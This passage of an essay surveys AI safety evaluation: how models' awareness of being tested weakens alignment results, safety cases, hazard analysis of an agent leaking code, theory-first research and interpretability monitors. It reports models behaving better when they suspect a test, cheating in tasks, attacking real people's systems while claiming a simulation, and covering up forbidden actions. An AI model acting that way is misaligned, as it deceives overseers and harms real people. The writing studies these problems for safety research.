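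Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. Their tests would expose such a model 90% of the time if it couldn't tell that it was being tested, and an aligned model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned becomes

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1%

Now suppose that a misaligned model usually notices the tests and plays along, so that they expose it only 10% of the time:

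(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9%

The same clean result now tells the reviewers almost nothing.

METR (2026) accepted that the risk of sabotage from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment results. The problem has since grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

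A model can consider that possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% doesn't measure how much the results are distorted. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring that by using tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases in which awareness of a test affected a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the result for Mythos 5.2 as 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that suspects a test may be more careful because it thinks somebody is watching, or less careful because it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

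There is some evidence of the first effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a few days' work on one environment. Fable 5.2 may also have cheated less because the line hinted that cheating would count against it. Either explanation poses the same problem for a developer, because a test that the model could identify would show only about a fifth as much cheating as there was without the label.

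The July incident, in which Mythos 5's targets were real, is an example of the second effect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. It often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

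So good behaviour in a test that the model can recognise as a test is little evidence that it is safe, though misbehaviour still counts against it. Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of this problem, and METR counted Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use in the model's favour. But ordinary users rarely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe. Another option is to rely less on tests and monitor the model while it works, usually by having a second AI system read its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

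### Safety cases that begin with the design

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York make the more basic complaint that AI developers start the safety argument too late. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Engineers in these industries begin the safety case when they begin the design, and they revise it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step in that argument. Most work on AI safety cases concerns the decision to release a finished model, and Feakins and colleagues say it amounts to arguing that the developer looked for problems and found none.

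They add that supporters of AI safety cases usually defend the idea by citing its record in nuclear power and aviation. If AI developers adopt the name without the engineering methods, that record does not support their safety cases.

In the York approach, a developer first lists the hazards and removes those it can. It then reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest and records what remains. For instance, a model may be able to explain how to make biological weapons because its training data covered related subjects. The developer can't remove every such passage from so much data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is imperfect, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as the model flattering users more.

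A developer who works backward from a safety claim before training starts can use the result to design the model. For example, the developer can derive a condition on the training data from the claim that the model can't help make a weapon. Once the model is finished, a failed claim can delay the release or lead to extra safeguards, but changing what the model learned is much harder.

Anthropic's report partly answers this criticism. It covers models in use inside the company as well as released ones, and two of its reasons for claim 3 concern how training works. It also records some mistakes in development. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists sections on misaligned behaviour that the company directly trained on, grading that put pressure on models' written reasoning, and unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. An engineer would want all of these in a hazard log, but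 Anthropic used them to assess models it had already built.

Starting earlier would not supply the missing evidence either. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates come from tests of behaviour, so they are open to the same doubt as Anthropic's. Under British safety law, operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", but they can stop when the burden of a further measure would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. To apply that rule, a developer must know roughly how much each measure reduces the risk, and nobody can yet estimate that for a severely misaligned model.

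### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

A developer who writes a safety case knows from the start what it has to conclude. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who need to show that a model is safe may look harder for reassuring results than for alarming ones, and may explain the alarming ones away.

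Staff can wrongly clear a dangerous model without anybody lying. Suppose a test exposes a dangerous model 80% of the time. The staff run five independent versions of the test, find faults in the versions that give alarming results, and report one that gave a clean result. A dangerous model now passes if at least one version misses the problem. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a single test.

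Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. Safety engineers have long criticised "paper safety", in which a document is written only to approve a decision already made. A proper safety case is built on evidence about risks collected throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. In the example, a complete log would show all five results. However, the company would still choose the hazards, design the tests and decide which results to trust, so the log would make the bias easier to see but wouldn't remove the motive for it.

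Another proposal is for reviewers to read the safety case alongside a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced. They say that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the idea was originally meant to replace safety cases.

The pressure that worries Greenblatt is also visible outside formal reports. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces several criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, said that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Outside review is the most practical remedy so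 far. METR has twice told Anthropic that its argument was inadequate, though in one case it agreed with the conclusion. However, METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish its October review.

### What laws and company policies require

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. AI developers have looser duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. It lets them set their own thresholds and doesn't specify how strong a developer's safety argument must be. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signatories that develop the most capable models must justify in detail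 why a model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would stop holding.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to safety cases in their own frameworks, and Anthropic's risk reports exist because of its scaling policy. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. He also says that a separate framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance, has no binding provisions on internal use of its models, which would include the use of a system such as Model 2 that was available only to its own staff. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

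## Arguments for and against starting from requirements

The engineers at York want AI developers to begin the safety argument when they begin the design. MIRI and others want to begin even earlier, by deriving requirements before anyone knows what kind of system will have to meet them. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether this is sensible.

### Systems that nobody can test yet

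The simplest argument for working backward is that nobody can run experiments on a system that doesn't exist. In a 2015 account of its approach, MIRI called extensive testing of smarter-than-human AI "essential, but not sufficient". Its example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Human designers use capacitors for this, but the search instead found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. MIRI concluded that people need to understand how a powerful search works, and why it should find only acceptable solutions, before letting it act in the world.

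The example also supports the argument against starting from requirements. Bird and Layzell learned about the radio by running the search on a real board, and a list of requirements for oscillators would probably not have mentioned it.

Researchers also have far more to experiment on than they did in 2015. Those who favour experiments expect superintelligent systems to develop from present ones and keep some of their features, so they think studying present models narrows down what a theory has to cover. Defenders of theory answer that a capable AI system might invent an entirely new kind of AI. That possibility casts equal doubt on the experiments and on any theory that assumes a particular kind of agent, such as an expected-utility maximiser.

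### Problems that more computing power wouldn't solve

MIRI chose its problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. For example, suppose someone wants a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The computer controls factories and laboratories, and it may take anything apart to get carbon. The problem is to work out what program it should run.

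For some tasks, we know how a computer could find the best answers if it had unlimited computing power. One example is an indestructible box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The computer can treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It discards the guesses that don't fit what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and picks the answers they predict will score highest. It never has to look inside a guess, because each one predicts the score directly. The box must be indestructible because otherwise the computer's best plan would probably be to open it and set the score to the maximum.

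A computer built to make diamond wouldn't be given a score for how much it had made. It would have to find the carbon atoms bonded to four others in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI didn't know how to write such a program for a computer of any size, and took this as a sign that people didn't yet understand the problem. Six years later, Christiano and colleagues started from honesty instead of diamond production and arrived at much the same difficulty, ontology identification. That is some evidence that the difficulty is real and doesn't just come from how MIRI framed the question.

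MIRI uses chess to show how an answer in principle can help. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because its moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. No practical program searches the whole tree, but the programs that later beat human champions relied on the idea.

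Trained networks have mastered language without any comparable theory, though computers were nowhere near doing so in 2015. This doesn't count against MIRI's argument, because MIRI had listed language among the tasks that people could already solve with unlimited computing power. A better objection is that unlimited computing power can make a problem harder. A search through every possible plan will certainly find the one that opens the box, while a weaker system might never find it. Requirements for the unlimited search may therefore be stricter than any real system needs. A solution in principle can also remain impractical for a long time, as logical induction has.

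### Planning back from a good outcome

Orthogonal, an organisation that works on the theory of agents, calls its method backchaining. Researchers start from an "at least remotely plausible" story of how the world avoids a catastrophe caused by AI, then work out what they would have to produce for the story to come true. Orthogonal wants to avoid spending years on confusing questions that turn out not to matter, and gives "what does GPT4 want?" as an example.

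In Orthogonal's own story, researchers write a goal entirely in mathematics, with no human words for an AI system to interpret. The goal must be one that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would pursue in a desirable way. They then design a real system that takes the goal as input and pursues it well enough.

Research chosen by working backward is only as relevant as the scenario it assumes. Orthogonal assumes that the AI system will have to leave its makers' control and improve itself enormously, so its goal must stay right through changes that nobody can foresee. If people can keep correcting their systems, the goal doesn't need to be that robust. Orthogonal expects its plan to work in fewer than half of possible futures, and perhaps fewer than a tenth, but considers it the best available. Finding one promising route back from the goal doesn't show that there are no others.

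A definition of complete success is more useful than a single story because people can check any plan against it. Suppose success means that no AI system seizes power against people's wishes and that people get most of the benefits superintelligent AI could bring. Locking a superintelligent system in a vault where nobody can talk to it achieves only the first. An international ban also achieves only the first, and only while every country keeps to it. Someone who spends a career improving the vault might never notice that people are missing out on the benefits. Christiano's three tests for alignment methods also give people a standard to check plans against.

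A definition of success can be too demanding. If success means building a system that people would trust with unlimited power forever, almost every proposal looks hopeless. It is much easier to build systems that do valuable work without trying to take over, and people could use those systems to help align the next ones. Someone who works backward has to choose between these goals first, and won't learn from the later analysis if the choice was wrong.

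### When a definition replaces the idea

Researchers can also make a vague idea exact too soon. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) describes a temptation to rush from a muddled discussion to an improvised mathematical definition, and then to study the definition. People are so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they forget to check whether the definition fits the idea. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness, roughly the property of acting in pursuit of a goal, and had even argued that there was little need to look at how anyone would apply the concept. Shimi also warns against judging definitions by elegance or generality, as mathematicians do, rather than accuracy.

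John Wentworth, who had pointed out Shimi's mistake, recommends defining the idea for one use at a time and then trying to unify the results. He doesn't expect to succeed with fewer than three uses, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map. The 2015 work on corrigibility considered only one use, a shutdown button, which is too few by that standard.

An argument for defining ideas early is that mistakes are much easier to find in a precise definition than in a vague idea. Soares and colleagues discovered that their agent would build a mechanical arm to press its own button because they could calculate its behaviour from a formula. Nobody could have calculated this for an agent described only as "not minding" whether it is on or off. The argument holds as long as people keep comparing the definition with the idea, and Shimi complains that they often don't. But Shimi is warning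 people trained in mathematics, and encourages philosophers and social scientists to build more mathematical models.

### Ideal agents and trained networks

Much of the theory concerns agents with explicit beliefs and goals, and a trained network may have neither. Critics ask why, if the mathematics applies to every agent, nobody has used it to find out whether a chatbot updates its beliefs like a logical inductor.

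In a reply quoted by Orthogonal, Eliezer Yudkowsky says the theory was supposed to find "a coherent target" for developers to get into a system by any means, possibly including deep learning. On this view, the theory describes what today's networks should become, so it doesn't matter that they don't match it now. MIRI compares the theory to probability theory, which explains why a system can never learn something to which it has assigned a probability of zero, even though nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

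However, a target is useful only if developers can measure how far a network is from it. Thornley's requirements do well by this standard, because Cullen and colleagues could count how often language models gave something up to influence their own shutdown. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for tiling agents.

### Starting from what must not happen

Engineers in aviation, rail and the car industry often begin with the losses they want to prevent. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies one of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to a scenario from a published safety case sketch. An AI agent of unknown trustworthiness does research inside an AI company, and the company worries that it will leak confidential code. The analysis has four stages:

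1. List the losses that the company would find unacceptable, and the *hazards*, which are conditions that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint. "The agent sends confidential data to outsiders" becomes "the agent must not send confidential data to outsiders".
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. Here it includes the staff, the models that monitor the agent, a human auditor and the software that connects them, with every instruction and all the feedback that passes between them.
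3. For each instruction, ask how it could lead to a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe instructions.

The third stage always uses the same four questions. For the instruction to shut the agent down, Mylius gets these answers:

| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the instruction? | The agent leaks code and keeps running |
| What if somebody gives it and that does harm? | Staff shut the agent down when it has leaked nothing |
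| What if it comes at the wrong time? | Staff shut the agent down too long after it tries to leak code |
| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | Staff keep the agent off long after they have dealt with the leak |

An agent could satisfy all five of the 2015 desiderata for corrigibility and still do great damage in the first and third cases. The desiderata concern the agent's reasons, but in those cases people press the button late or not at all. Hazard analysis catches such cases because it includes people as part of the system.

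Deriving constraints from hazards is much weaker when applied to the agent itself, because an analyst can do it without considering what the agent would have to want in order to respect those constraints. Mylius applies the method to the system around the model and leaves the model's inner workings to other research. An analyst could draw an arrow labelled "shut down" from the staff to the agent without discovering that too large a reward for shutting down gives the agent a reason to provoke the instruction. Soares and colleagues found this problem by working backward from an agent that obeyed the instruction.

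Mylius concludes that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. AI companies mostly describe less structured approaches, such as workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. The demonstration covers only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe instructions. A pilot study that Mylius cites provides better evidence, but from ordinary software. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service, and an analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

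A full analysis is a lot of work. Mylius's diagram has at least 24 kinds of instruction, so an analyst has to ask the four questions nearly a hundred times, and each question often has several answers. Mylius suggests that language models could take over more of this work because the method is systematic. But if the model that fills in the table is untrustworthy, it might leave out an important case.

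### Starting from the models that exist

Other researchers look for problems in current models and fix them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes their best argument, a discovery from 2025. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8%.

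Theorists, including Dalrymple and colleagues, had foreseen the general problem. But Anthropic could not have learned from theory alone that the problem was occurring in this model, how much difference it made, or that such a simple correction would partly work.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, combines this kind of work with some backward planning. Researchers start from an account of how AI could turn out well and choose a distant aim that would help, which they call a North Star, such as getting models to stop behaving differently in tests. Then they look for a *proxy task* that they can try on a current model and whose success they can check, such as suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. The chain of reasoning has to end, as Pappus's did, in something that people can already do.

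Proxy tasks have their own version of Shimi's trap, because researchers can get better at the task without getting closer to the aim. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. The team had a similar problem in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. It judged them mainly by how accurately a small number of parts could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing the prediction that detectors built from these parts would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false.

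Improving existing models also can't reveal a problem before some model has it. Before any AI system could build a successor, Soares and colleagues found a conflict between building one that can be stopped and pursuing a goal without compromise.

### A nearer target for interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from a distant goal to nearer ones. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, the team announced that it now concentrates on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new work that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

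Lindsey explains that the company needs such help now. What models write may reveal less and less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are making better progress at turning its internal activity into text.

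*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of a language model: one turns a list of numbers from inside a model into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods.

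A breaker in ARC's game of builder and breaker would ask whether this tool's descriptions could help to rebuild the numbers without being true. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and since the two copies learn together, they might come to use some words in a way that misleads people. ARC's distinction between an honest reporter and one that merely does well in training therefore matters for a tool that researchers already use. Monitors based on such tools now run on Anthropic's models in everyday use, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

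For many purposes, complete understanding was a narrower condition, in Polya's sense, than anybody needed. The correction to Sonnet 4.5 worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. But proving that a model has no hidden aims may require nearly complete understanding, which tools that are usually right won't provide.

The distant target may also be closer than it looks. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change about a year before Anthropic's, partly because it was disappointed with progress, but it couldn't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time. In November 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarised new results from Goodfire, a company that argues individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers assumed. Removing the weakest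 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to have a single function that people could name. It is unknown whether the same is true of the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret.
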